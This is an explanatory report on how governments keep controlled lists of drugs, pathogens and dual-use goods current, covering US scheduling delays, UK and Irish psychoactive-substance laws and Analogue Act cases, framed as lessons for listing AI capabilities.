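# Keeping controlled lists current: drugs, pathogens, dual-use goods and what they teach about listing AI capabilities

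## What a controlled list does and why it falls behind

A controlled list is a legally binding list of items whose possession, sale, transfer or export a government restricts. Governments keep such lists for drugs of abuse, for pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons, and for dual-use items, which are goods, programs and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Some entries name a single item, such as one molecule, and others describe a group. The restrictions apply only to what the entries cover, so a chemist who slightly alters a listed drug may be able to sell the result legally until officials amend the list. A government that tried to list dangerous AI capabilities would have the same problem with software that changes from month to month.

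In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 divides drugs among five schedules. Schedule I, the most restrictive, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) adds drugs to the schedules after consulting the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

The US select agent list does a similar job for pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Anyone who holds anything on the list must register with the government and admit inspectors. Officials review the list at least every two years.

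The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary association of 42 states that agree by consensus which arms and dual-use items to put under export control. It is not a treaty and, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, it has no formal mechanism for enforcing compliance. Each member applies the agreed entries through its national controls.

### Why lawmakers use lists

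A controlled list settles which drugs count as dangerous before anyone stands trial. If a law banned only "dangerous drugs", judges and juries would have to decide case by case which drugs those were. With a list, people can look up a drug's name in advance, and prosecutors can use a laboratory report to identify the molecule instead of arguing about its pharmacology.

The prosecutor still has to prove what the defendant knew. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains in *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* that it is enough to prove he knew he was dealing with some scheduled drug, or knew which drug he had. Someone who knowingly sells heroin is guilty even if he doesn't know that heroin is scheduled. Cases about unlisted drugs that resemble listed ones are much harder to prosecute. The Justice Department describes them as burdensome because each raises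 "complex chemical and scientific issues" about that particular molecule.

Lists also let an agency supply technical detail that would otherwise require a new law each time. Congress can add a drug to the schedules by statute, but the DEA can do it by rule. Officials seem to value naming a drug explicitly even when doing so doesn't change its legal status. In November 2026, for example, the DEA (2026) published a rule listing 3-chloromethcathinone by name, although Schedule I already covered it.

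### Ordinary scheduling in the United States

Ordinary drug scheduling is slow, which makes it a useful baseline for judging faster designs. Section 811 of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. The DEA, acting for the Attorney General, can start it on its own initiative, at the request of HHS or on a petition from any interested party. The DEA first gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. If HHS recommends against control, the DEA cannot list the drug. If HHS recommends control and the DEA also finds substantial evidence of potential for abuse, the DEA publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Interested parties can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The DEA then answers the comments in a final rule. Section 811 requires HHS to deliver its evaluation "within a reasonable time" but sets no deadline in days for the evaluation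 or for the DEA's proposal.

Both agencies work through eight statutory factors, as the DEA did in its proposal to list diphenidine (Federal Register, 2026). Diphenidine is a dissociative hallucinogen related in structure to PCP and ketamine.

| Factor | What the agencies had on diphenidine |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Actual or relative potential for abuse | Overdose reports, internet sales, and the same action on the brain's NMDA receptors as PCP and ketamine |
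| 2. Pharmacological effect | Receptor studies and animal tests; no clinical studies |
| 3. State of scientific knowledge | Known chemistry, partly known metabolism, no established therapeutic use |
| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | On the illicit market from 2013, sold online as "research chemicals" and "herbal blends" |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Encounters in 11 US states; 61 seizure reports worldwide from 2018 to 2020 |
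| 6. Risk to public health | At least five associated deaths, with other drugs also present in the reported cases; impaired driving in several countries |
| 7. Dependence liability | No clinical studies; the agencies inferred it from similar drugs |
| 8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a listed drug | It is not |

Factors 4 and 5 concern a record of abuse, which can build up only once people are taking the drug, so the procedure includes some delay by design. But the Act does not strictly require officials to wait for casualties. Under factor 1, they may infer that a new drug has a potential for abuse if it acts similarly to a listed drug.

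The DEA proposed placing DOI, a psychedelic that scientists use in research, in Schedule I, although the medical literature contains no documented human use of it. Both sides agreed on that fact at a later hearing, according to the administrative law judge's opinion, *Recommended Rulings, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Decision* (Soeffing, 2025).

Some of the slowness may come from two agencies doing the same work. For diphenidine, HHS wrote an eight-factor analysis and the DEA then wrote another. The legal scholar Marks (2025) argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* that Congress meant to give the science to HHS and the law enforcement questions to the DEA, and that the DEA has since taken over much of the science. HHS holds that its scientific findings bind the DEA throughout the process, while the DEA holds that they stop binding once it has published a proposal. Marks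 sides with HHS. But section 811 directs the Attorney General to consider all eight factors, so at least part of the overlap comes from the statute.

### Where the time goes

Listing lag is the time from an item's first appearance to the day controls on it take effect. It has five stages. The item appears on the market, someone detects it, officials assess it, they decide to list it, and the decision takes effect.

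Chemists first made diphenidine in 1924, but for a drug list the delay counts from 2013, when people began to sell it. US police first came across it in 2014. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control it internationally in April 2021, and the DEA did not send its data to HHS until January 2022. The DEA published the final rule on 21 September 2026, about thirteen years after sales began.

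Detecting a new drug is harder than a "first encounter" date suggests. The DEA relies on a database to which forensic laboratories voluntarily report the drugs they identify in seized material. A DEA pharmacologist testified before Soeffing that reports of an unlisted drug depend on whether the laboratory has a reference standard for it, a verified sample for comparison. Not all laboratories have one. The counts are therefore a minimum, and they probably fall furthest below the true figure when a drug is new.

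Two other cases, the stimulant 4-fluoroamphetamine (4-FA) and a group of five tryptamine hallucinogens, help to show which stage takes longest. *Placement of 4-Fluoroamphetamine in Schedule I* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the DEA's account of 4-FA's history. The DEA proposed to list the five tryptamines in 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), withdrew the proposal that July (UCLA EHS, *Federal Register Notice- Withdrawal of Proposed Rule*, 2022), and proposed the same five again in 2026.

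| Drug | DEA asks HHS | HHS replies | DEA proposes listing | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five tryptamines | December 2008 | March to August 2012 | January 2022; again September 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| 4-FA | September 2019 | March 2021 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| Diphenidine | January 2022 | November 2022 | May 2026 | September 2026 |

In every row, the longest stage before a first proposal is the wait after HHS has replied. It lasted three and a half years for diphenidine, over four for 4-FA and more than nine for the tryptamines. Culture Magazine reported a DEA official's estimate that the agency's eight-factor analysis takes three to six months. If that is about right, nobody was working on the files for most of those years.

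Abolishing notice and comment would have saved only months from a process that lasted years. The 4-FA proposal drew nine comments and no request for a hearing, and the final rule followed in about seven months. The final rule for diphenidine took less than four months.

A contested listing can take longer. The DEA proposed to list DOI and a related drug, DOC, in December 2023, after withdrawing an earlier attempt in 2022. It received about 150 comments, three parties obtained a hearing, and a judge heard the case over six days in November 2024. He issued his recommendation in June 2025, eighteen months after the proposal, but the DEA would still need to issue a rule to list the drugs. Such hearings are rare, however. Gorsline and Hardman, in *Dispatch From the DEA*, describe this one as the first in-person hearing on a substantive challenge to the scheduling of a psychedelic since the MDMA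 case of the mid-1980s.

Diphenidine turned up in few US seizures, and low priority is a likely reason for the wait, so these dates don't show how quickly the United States responds to a drug that is killing people. For urgent cases, the DEA has temporary scheduling, an emergency power to place a drug in Schedule I for two years, with a possible one-year extension.

A faster route was also available for 4-FA. After the UN voted to control it in 2018, the Act allowed a temporary order under one of the milder schedules, but the departments did not follow the consultation procedure that leads to one. So the baseline partly reflects officials not using the faster tools they had.

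### Why some variants are always unlisted

Even a much quicker procedure leaves a gap if sellers keep producing new variants. Suppose a new variant appears every six months and listing each one takes twelve months. Variant A comes out in January and variant B in July. The following January, the control on A takes effect just as C comes out, so B and C are on sale. In July, the control on B takes effect and D comes out. From the first July onwards, two unlisted variants are always on sale, even though the list keeps growing.

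More generally, the average number of unlisted variants on sale is the listing lag divided by the interval between new variants:

N = L / T

If a new variant appears every six months and each is controlled twelve months after it appears, two unlisted variants are on sale at any time. Cutting the lag to six months reduces that to one, and with a lag of three months, one unlisted variant is on sale half the time. To reach zero, the control must already apply on the day a variant appears, so the list entry has to cover variants its drafters have not yet seen.

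The formula assumes that sellers launch variants on a fixed timetable. They might instead wait to launch the next one until the current one becomes illegal. Exactly one unlisted variant would then always be on sale, whatever the lag, and faster listing would only make new variants arrive more often. A twelve-month lag would bring one new drug a year, and a three-month lag would bring four.

It also assumes that officials can process variants as fast as they arrive. If two appear each year and the agency can list only one, the backlog grows by one every year. The international figures show a similar gap. Ramaekers, Bade and Hall (2026), in *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, report that authorities have detected over 1,400 new psychoactive substances since 2009. These are recently marketed drugs that the UN drug conventions do not yet control. The UN has brought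 about 87 of them under control since 2014. Roughly 80 or 90 arrive each year, and the UN lists seven or eight. The real backlog is much smaller than the difference, because most of these drugs quickly disappear from the market without being banned. The drugs that matter are those that persist, and officials cannot easily tell in the first few months which ones will.

### Two errors and five tests

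A list can leave out a hazard or include something harmless, and a single definition can do both. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that a US definition of fentanyl-related drugs, which is based on chemical structure, may include compounds with no effect and may miss dangerous opioids chemically unrelated to fentanyl.

Officials who wait for proof of harm leave dangerous drugs on sale in the meantime, while those who list on suspicion restrict some compounds that turn out to be harmless or even useful. With a given amount of evidence, officials can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Better information can reduce both. Making entries easy to remove limits the harm from mistaken listings, because they do not last.

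Speed alone is a poor measure of whether a design kept pace. The obvious first test is still listing lag, the time it takes for an item to be listed, provided the count starts when the item appeared rather than when an agency opened a file. For diphenidine, the lag is thirteen years counted from its appearance, but less than five counted from the opening of a file.

An entry that names a single molecule is, almost by definition, poor at covering successors, the items that replace a newly controlled one on the market. The diphenidine entry, for example, covers the drug's salts and isomers (compounds with the same atoms in a different arrangement) but not the next drug in the family.

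The third test is ease of proof, meaning whether a prosecutor can show with a routine laboratory result that an item falls under the entry, or whether rival experts have to argue about it. Broader wording improves coverage but can make proof harder.

The burden on lawful users is a separate test of a listing, because Schedule I requires anyone who works with the drug to register, store it securely, take inventories and keep records. The DEA found only three domestic suppliers of diphenidine and expected few researchers, so the burden there was probably small. Three of the nine commenters on 4-FA warned that listing it would hamper research. The DEA replied in the Federal Register that Schedule I does not rule out research and that scientists can apply for permission.

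Finally, officials need to be able to remove entries that turn out to be mistaken or obsolete. Under section 811, taking a drug off the schedules requires the same HHS evaluation and formal rulemaking as putting it on. Ramaekers and colleagues compare drug classification to a ratchet because loosening a control takes stronger evidence than imposing it did, and the control hinders the research that could supply that evidence.

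## Four ways to define what is controlled

Lawmakers can list controlled items by name, or they can define them by structure, by resemblance to something already listed or by effect. The last three methods also cover variants that nobody has seen yet, but they differ in what a prosecutor must prove and in how early a seller can find out that he is breaking the law.

A named entry identifies one specific item, which a laboratory can confirm and a seller can look up in advance. In the United States, the prosecutor must also prove what the seller knew. In the UK, where the main drug list is the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, someone charged with possessing a listed drug with intent to supply it must instead raise his ignorance as a defence. The Court of Appeal explained in *Darshan Patel v R* (2025) that he must be acquitted if he neither believed nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that he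 had a controlled drug. The Act's wording requires him to prove this, but since a House of Lords ruling in 2001 he only has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecutor must then disprove his ignorance.

A generic entry covers every item that shares a stated structure, whether or not anyone has made it. British officials have drafted entries this way since the 1970s. They start from a core molecule, specify which chemical groups can appear at which positions, and exempt any medicines the definition would otherwise cover. The 2010 entry for cathinones, the stimulant family that includes mephedrone, covers versions with several kinds of group on the ring, longer carbon chains or various changes at the nitrogen atom, but exempts the antidepressant bupropion. Such entries can be very large. One that includes ten possible groups at each of three positions covers about a thousand molecules.

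A prosecutor relying on a generic entry needs a chemist to show that the molecule fits the description, but doesn't need evidence of the drug's effects. A seller who knows the structure can work out in advance whether the drug is controlled, though he may need a chemist too.

Generic entries still go out of date, because chemists can change the core itself. Within months of the cathinone entry, British sellers were advertising naphyrone, which has a double ring where the entry required a single one, and the government had to write another entry. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises British ministers, has had the same problem with nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids. In *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025), the UK government replied to a sixth supplement to the council's generic definition, and the ACMD (2026) was drafting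 more in March 2026.

An analogue clause treats an unlisted substance as controlled if it is sufficiently similar to a listed one. The prosecutor has to prove the similarity, which under the US version must be in both structure and effect. A seller can guess how a court would rule on a molecule but can't be certain until a court has ruled.

An effect-based definition controls items by what they do, whatever their structure. The prosecutor has to prove the effect and, under the British and Irish laws, something about what the seller knew or intended. Someone who sells a powder to get people high probably knows that the law covers him, but a seller may have no way to find out whether it covers a product whose effect experts dispute.

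### Adding a threshold

Any of these definitions can include a threshold, so that it applies only above a stated quantity, concentration or level of performance. Without a threshold, even a tiny amount may be controlled. The House of Lords held in 1982 that a person possesses a controlled drug if the amount is "visible, tangible and measurable", even if it is too small to use.

Darshan Patel thought Britain's list of controlled drugs covered cannabis only above a threshold of THC, its main intoxicant. In August 2020 he told Wiltshire Police that he was about to sell hemp products containing less than 0.2% THC and asked what he could not stock. An officer replied in November that the flowers and hash on his website were illegal even below 0.2%. Patel kept selling and later pleaded guilty. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the law was too unclear to convict him, but the court dismissed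 the appeal.

His mistake was understandable. The 0.2% figure came from EU rules on which hemp farmers could receive subsidies, and an Irish judge pointed out in 2022 that it was never a measure of whether a product was safe to consume. But in 2023 the Court of Appeal had upheld a decision to halt the prosecution of importers whose low-THC cannabis was lawfully grown in Italy, because EU trade law still applied when they imported it. So even a named entry doesn't always give clear notice, especially when another body of law conflicts with it.

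### One variant under each definition

Suppose a list names a stimulant, Q. A chemist replaces one hydrogen atom on Q's ring with a fluorine atom and starts selling the result, fluoro-Q, as a party drug in January.

| Definition | Does it cover fluoro-Q in January? | What the prosecutor must prove | When the seller can know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entry for Q | No | No case until officials add fluoro-Q | In advance |
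| Generic entry for Q with fluorine allowed on the ring | Yes | That the molecule fits the description | In advance, from the structure |
| Analogue clause | Probably | That fluoro-Q is similar enough to Q | For certain, only after a ruling |
| Effect-based definition | Yes, if it is psychoactive | That it has the effect, and that he sold it for people to take | Once he knows what it does |

The answers change if tests show that fluoro-Q has no effect. The generic entry still covers it, which burdens any chemist who wants to use it for something else. Neither the effect-based definition nor an analogue clause that requires a similar effect covers it.

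If the chemist instead finds a structurally unrelated molecule with the same effect as Q, only the effect-based definition covers it. Governments therefore tend to combine these methods. The UK has named and generic entries in its 1971 Act, and an effect-based law for most substances outside those entries.

### Pathogens and machines

Pathogen lists involve a similar choice between naming species and specifying genetic sequences. An entry that names a species is easy to apply, because laboratories can identify most species reliably. But it may cover a harmless, weakened strain, and it misses a harmless species that someone has given a dangerous gene. An entry based on genetic sequence can catch that gene, even in a DNA fragment ordered by post. But it works by matching sequences, so it can miss a different sequence that produces a protein with the same function.

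A definition by function, such as "any virus able to spread between people and kill them", would cover pathogens that nobody has described. But it could be hard to prove that a new virus fits the definition. A laboratory can test a drug on cells in a dish, but the decisive experiment for a virus might be one that no responsible laboratory should do, so officials would often have to rely on predictions.

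Export lists mostly define machine tools by performance, for example by how precisely a tool returns to the same position. An engineer can measure that, and the entry also covers later models. If the lists named particular models, a manufacturer could get round them with a small redesign and a new model number. Unlike lists of drugs, performance-based entries cover more as they age, because ordinary machines improve and more of them pass the threshold. An entry written for a few specialised tools can end up covering equipment that any workshop can buy.

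### Ireland's 2010 Act

Ireland was an early test of an effect-based drug law. By 2010, "head shops", which sell pipes and other drug paraphernalia, were openly selling unlisted drugs across the country. McDonnell (2011), in *Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010*, wrote that listing had become "cumbersome and ineffective". The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, offered a "catch all" approach in a statement on drugsandalcohol.ie (2010).

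Under the *Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010*, a substance is psychoactive if it can cause dependence, or if it can stimulate or depress the central nervous system enough to cause hallucinations or a "significant" change in mood, thinking, behaviour or movement. The Act excludes medicines, authorised animal remedies, alcohol, tobacco, food and drugs already on the ordinary list. The minister can exclude other things by order.

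It is an offence to sell such a substance knowing that it is for human consumption, or being reckless about whether it is. Sellers often label these drugs as something else, such as plant food, so the Act lets a court look beyond the label to what the seller told customers, whether there was drug equipment on the premises, and whether the price and quantity made sense for any lawful use. If it is then reasonable to assume that the seller knew the substance was for human consumption, the court presumes that he did unless the evidence satisfies it otherwise.

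Police can also act before a trial. A superintendent who believes that someone is selling a psychoactive substance can order the person to stop immediately. If the person ignores the order, the police can ask a court for a stronger one. They need a laboratory certificate to get it, and breaching the court's order is a crime.

Ireland had 102 head shops in May 2010. By early November only 12 were open, and police suspected none of them of selling harmful psychoactive products, according to a ministerial reply in the Dáil Debates' *Written Answers* (2010). The Act can't account for the whole fall, because it came into force only in late August, and the government had already added about 200 substances to the ordinary drug list in May.

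### The UK's 2016 Act

The UK followed in May 2016 with its *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, which covers anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the Act exempts it. A substance has such an effect if it changes someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Unlike the Irish definition, this one does not require the change to be significant. Neither Act requires the prosecutor to show that the substance is harmful.

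The Act exempts medicinal products, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, food, and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act, as well as health care and ethically approved research. To add a substance to the exemptions, ministers must consult the ACMD and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Ministers therefore still have a list to keep current, but it now names what people may sell. If the drafters forgot a legitimate product, selling it could be illegal until Parliament approves an exemption.

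*The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (Barrister Blogger, 2016) notes that the Act's definition probably covers air freshener, flowers and incense, but calls the point slightly frivolous because nobody would prosecute a florist. The offences themselves give better protection. For possession with intent to supply, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew or suspected that the substance was psychoactive and meant someone to take it for that effect. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years. Possession for personal use is legal, except in prisons and other places of custody.

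Cases involving nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, tested both the exemptions and the definition. The gas is an anaesthetic and the propellant in whipped-cream canisters, and people also inhale it from balloons. In August 2017, judges in London and Taunton treated it as an exempt medicinal product, and the defendants went free. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* called the result a "legal lottery".

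Four other men then used the same argument to appeal their convictions. The Court of Appeal rejected it in *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), because the men's canisters came from the catering trade and were meant for recreational use. It accepted that the law could treat two chemically identical products differently, depending on their circumstances. One of the four, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit, and at his trial the prosecution had to disprove his claim that they were for whipping cream in his small catering business.

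Just before the hearing, the men's lawyers also produced a report by the neuropsychopharmacologist David Nutt. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017), he argued that the gas fell outside the definition largely because its effect on the central nervous system was only indirect. The court refused to admit the report, and in *R v Rochester* the following year it confirmed that indirect effects count.

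That ruling also unsettled the legal position of alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", which people inhale for a brief high and which some gay and bisexual men use to make sex easier. Poppers widen blood vessels outside the brain, and the ACMD had advised in 2016 that a psychoactive substance must act on the brain directly. The minister responsible, Bradley (2016), accepted this and dropped plans to exempt poppers, since they fell outside the definition. *Rochester* concerned a different substance and the wording of the Act had not changed, but after the ruling poppers did need an exemption, and selling them became legally doubtful.

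Shops still sell poppers as room deodorisers or leather cleaner. The ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)* warns that labels saying "not for inhalation" may lead some users to swallow the liquid, which is much more dangerous than inhaling it. The council recommended an exemption in 2024 and was still waiting for the government's response in March 2026.

### What happened after the UK ban

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the years before and after the ban. In the table, "new drugs" means drugs within the Act's scope, although the survey questions may also have covered some others.

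| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used new drugs in the past year | 244,000 (2015/16) | 121,000 (2017/18) |
| Share of users who last got them from a shop | 25% (2015/16) | 15% (2017/18, including nitrous oxide) |
| Deaths involving new drugs, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving new drugs, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |
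| Adults in treatment for new drugs in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
| Drugs identified in the UK for the first time | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

The Act had its greatest effect on open sales. Within six months, police reported that 31 head shops had closed and that 332 retailers had stopped selling new drugs. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 68 shut down or dropped the products when the ban took effect, and another 17 said they were moving to the EU.

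Street dealers took over part of the trade, particularly in synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. But the number of users fell by about half, so the drug-reform group Transform's conclusion in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the trade had "just shifted" to dealers seems too strong for the population as a whole. The fall was concentrated among people who also took other illegal drugs, 7.7% of whom had used a new drug in the year before the ban and 3.5% two years later. These people were already breaking drug laws, so higher prices and fewer sellers probably explain the fall better than respect for the law does.

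It is less certain how much of this was due to the Act. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so the Home Office had no comparison group. Shops in Scotland and Northern Ireland had largely stopped selling the drugs before the ban, after action under consumer protection law and other powers. In December 2016 the government also moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 Act, which carries heavier penalties. The household survey misses prisoners and most homeless people, and use of these drugs was especially common in both groups. The ban had no visible effect on nitrous oxide use; the share of adults under 60 who had used it was 2.3% in both 2013/14 and 2017/18.

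Deaths in England and Wales are too few to show a trend. Most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative related to Valium, usually taken with heroin, methadone or other drugs. Deaths involving etizolam rose from 100 in one year to 259 the next, although supplying it was already illegal under the new Act for nearly all of the second year. In December 2016 the ACMD asked for a temporary order under the 1971 Act. The minister refused because the order would have removed the offence of possessing etizolam in prison. The government listed the drug permanently in June 2017.

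### Does broader wording close the gap?

On paper, the UK Act reduced the listing lag to zero for drugs sold for their psychoactive effects. A seller can no longer stay legal by altering a molecule. The Home Office concluded that new drugs kept appearing after the ban, though its sample was small and a drug-testing service in Wales found fewer kinds of new drug, 73 compared with 128 the year before. Chemists still have other reasons to invent new drugs. Those who supply many countries have other countries' lists to avoid, and the Home Office suggested that the 1971 Act's heavier penalties also gave them a reason to avoid the drugs it lists.

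Proof also takes time. For a prosecution in Britain, a laboratory must match the seized drug to a reference standard, and government scientists must supply evidence, usually from tests on cells, that the compound is psychoactive. The scientists can reuse their statements for compounds they have already tested. For a new compound, the police have to commission the tests and then decide whether the case is worth pursuing. In practice, the tested compounds form something like a list, which a new drug has to join before a prosecution can succeed. Scottish prosecutors, who need corroborated evidence, brought no cases under the Act until May 2017, a year after it came into force.

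Courts have generally accepted the tests, rejecting arguments from defendants in several synthetic cannabinoid cases that such tests could not show an effect on people. By the end of 2017, the Act had produced about 270 prosecutions and 180 convictions in Great Britain. It is hard to say whether these numbers are low. Prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 cases under the Act in 2017 and about 42,000 under the 1971 Act, but the 1971 Act also covers possession and much larger markets.

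The loss of notice affects some sellers more than others. A dealer selling an unknown powder as a party drug has little reason to complain that he had no warning. Sellers of a product like poppers can complain, because its legal status depended on a question of pharmacology that the government's own advisers and the courts answered differently. An agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing rulings on particular products, but it would then have another list to maintain.

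British officials have kept listing drugs, partly because the 1971 Act allows heavier sentences and makes possession a crime. They added 29 in June 2017. In November 2023 they added nitrous oxide, seven years after Parliament passed a broader law aimed partly at that gas.

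## The US Federal Analogue Act and drugs no list names

The United States adopted an analogue clause thirty years before the UK's general ban on psychoactive substances. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one. Congress was targeting underground chemists who slightly altered a listed molecule and sold the result legally. The Act applies from a variant's first day on sale, so in principle there is no listing lag, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity in court.

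The definition, in section 802(32) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, has three clauses:

- Structure: the drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- Effect: its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- Claimed effect: a particular person says or intends that it has such an effect.

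The definition of an analogue excludes scheduled drugs, approved medicines and drugs in authorised clinical research. Section 813 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug only "to the extent intended for human consumption". A laboratory can therefore buy an unlisted compound for test-tube work without the Schedule I paperwork.

That condition also gives sellers a reason to label their products as something else. In 2018 Congress amended section 813 so that such a label alone is not enough to show that the seller didn't mean people to take the drug. Courts can also consider how the seller marketed the drug, whether it works for its advertised purpose, and how its price compares with the price of the product it is sold as.

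### Structure, effect or both

The three clauses are joined by "or", and prosecutors in a Colorado case about alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), a former antidepressant, argued that a drug qualified if it satisfied any one of them. The judge in *United States v. Forbes*, Babcock (1992), pointed out that this reading would make concentrated caffeine an analogue because of its effect, and powdered sugar an analogue if someone passed it off as cocaine. He also found that the House of Representatives' version of the bill had an "and" after the structure clause, which was dropped from the final text without explanation. He ruled that a drug must have a similar structure and must also either have a similar effect or be claimed to have one.

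Most courts have agreed that similarity in both structure and effect is necessary, according to *USA v. Galecki* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit itself assumed this without deciding it, as the Supreme Court had done in 2015, because the government accepted it in each case, so the question is still formally open. The Congressional Research Service described structure and effect as alternatives in 2025.

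The Act requires both, which makes it much narrower than the British and Irish laws, which also cover drugs structurally unrelated to any listed one. The Congressional Research Service adds that some synthetic drugs may not qualify because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several drug classes.

### No agreed test of similarity

In *Forbes*, the prosecution compared AET with two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. The DEA's own chemists disagreed with each other. One testified that AET was substantially similar because all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family and have some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Another said it was not, because AET has a different type of nitrogen group. Two university pharmacologists also thought it was not similar. The first DEA chemist acknowledged that reputable scientists disagreed even about which method to use.

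A federal prosecutor had already declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained the paperwork. Chemical companies were still selling the drug openly. Babcock dismissed the case, holding that the definition was unconstitutionally vague when applied to AET. In 1993 the DEA moved to list AET by emergency order, in a notice reproduced by the drug-information site Erowid.

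Babcock ruled as he did partly because a defendant did not have to know about the chemical similarity. The Supreme Court has since added a knowledge requirement, so a court might rule differently today. But chemists still have no agreed way to measure the similarity, as the *Galecki* case showed about three decades after Babcock's ruling.

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie ran Zencense, a company that made "spice", plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid, in this case XLR-11. The prosecution compared XLR-11 with JWH-018, a cannabinoid listed in March 2011. When the men took their case to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department summarised much of the evidence in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024).

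| What the prosecution had to prove | Evidence about XLR-11 |
| --- | --- |
| Similar structure | A chemist testified that it had exactly the same core as JWH-018 |
| Similar or greater effect | A pharmacologist testified that its effect was at least as strong |
| Intended for human consumption | Zencense called it potpourri but sold it to smoke shops, at about 90 times the price of potpourri |
| Knowledge | Zencense kept secret stores and changed drugs as each was listed |

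XLR-11 differs from JWH-018 in two places. It has an extra fluorine atom on its tail, and a small ring with four methyl groups where JWH-018 has a large double ring. The prosecution's chemist acknowledged that the double ring can help a molecule bind to its target, but he did not consider the change significant, since cannabinoids can bind without that ring. He was using the drug's likely effect to decide which structural differences mattered. This is reasonable chemistry, but it makes the statute's elements of structure and effect less independent than they look.

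In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defence lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) said experts on both sides had agreed that there was no objective scientific standard for "substantially similar". The judge told the jurors to give the phrase its everyday meaning. They convicted both men over XLR-11 but acquitted them over another cannabinoid, AM-2201. AM-2201 is the listed drug JWH-018 with one fluorine atom added, so its structure is closer to JWH-018 than XLR-11's is. Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal may have had nothing to do with chemistry, but a seller who had compared the molecules in advance would probably have predicted the opposite verdicts.

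The Ninth Circuit upheld the XLR-11 convictions. As Prelogar and colleagues describe its test, prosecutors can show similarity by proving that two molecules share a significant core and that the remaining differences don't materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. The court left open other ways to prove similarity. In a case about the industrial chemical GBL, the Eleventh Circuit quoted a trial judge who had relied on how quickly the body converts GBL into the listed drug GHB.

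Prelogar and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts does not make a law vague. Juries often choose between experts on DNA or fingerprints, and the American Chemical Society told Congress in the 1980s that "substantially similar" was meaningful to scientists. The comparison with DNA is only partly convincing, because DNA experts usually disagree about whether samples match, while the chemists in *Galecki* could agree on the position of every atom and still disagree about how much difference "substantially similar" allows.

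Congress could replace the phrase with a numerical score, since software can calculate how alike two molecules are. But different programs give different scores, and a chemist could design a drug to fall just below whatever cut-off Congress chose.

### What the seller has to know

*McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw) is the Supreme Court's main decision on the Act. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that imitate stimulants such as cocaine. The owner, Lois McDaniel, paid him $15 a gram and charged customers $30 to $70. McFadden marketed the powders under names like "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Yet he often labelled them "not for human consumption", or stated that they did not contain certain listed drugs or their analogues.

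Investigators bought powder at the store twice, and then McDaniel agreed to make five purchases from McFadden for them. Tests found three stimulants, MDPV, methylone and 4-MEC, and prosecutors charged McFadden with distributing analogues. He said he hadn't known that the law treated them as controlled substances. The judge told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly distributed something with an effect similar to a controlled drug's and meant people to take it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts. The appeals court affirmed, holding that the only mental state the law required was an intent for people to take the drug.

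The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. An analogue counts as a Schedule I drug, so the seller must know that he is dealing with a controlled substance, just as he must with heroin. Prosecutors can prove this in either of two ways:

- He knew that the drug was controlled, whether by the schedules or by the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know which drug it was.
- He knew the features that make it an analogue, namely its structure and its effect, even if he had never heard of the Act.

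Prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence to prove what a defendant knew, such as hiding the business, evading the police or knowing that customs officers seize the drug. The government argued that McFadden only had to know the drug was illegal or regulated under some law, while McFadden argued that he had to know its features. The court rejected both positions and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict.

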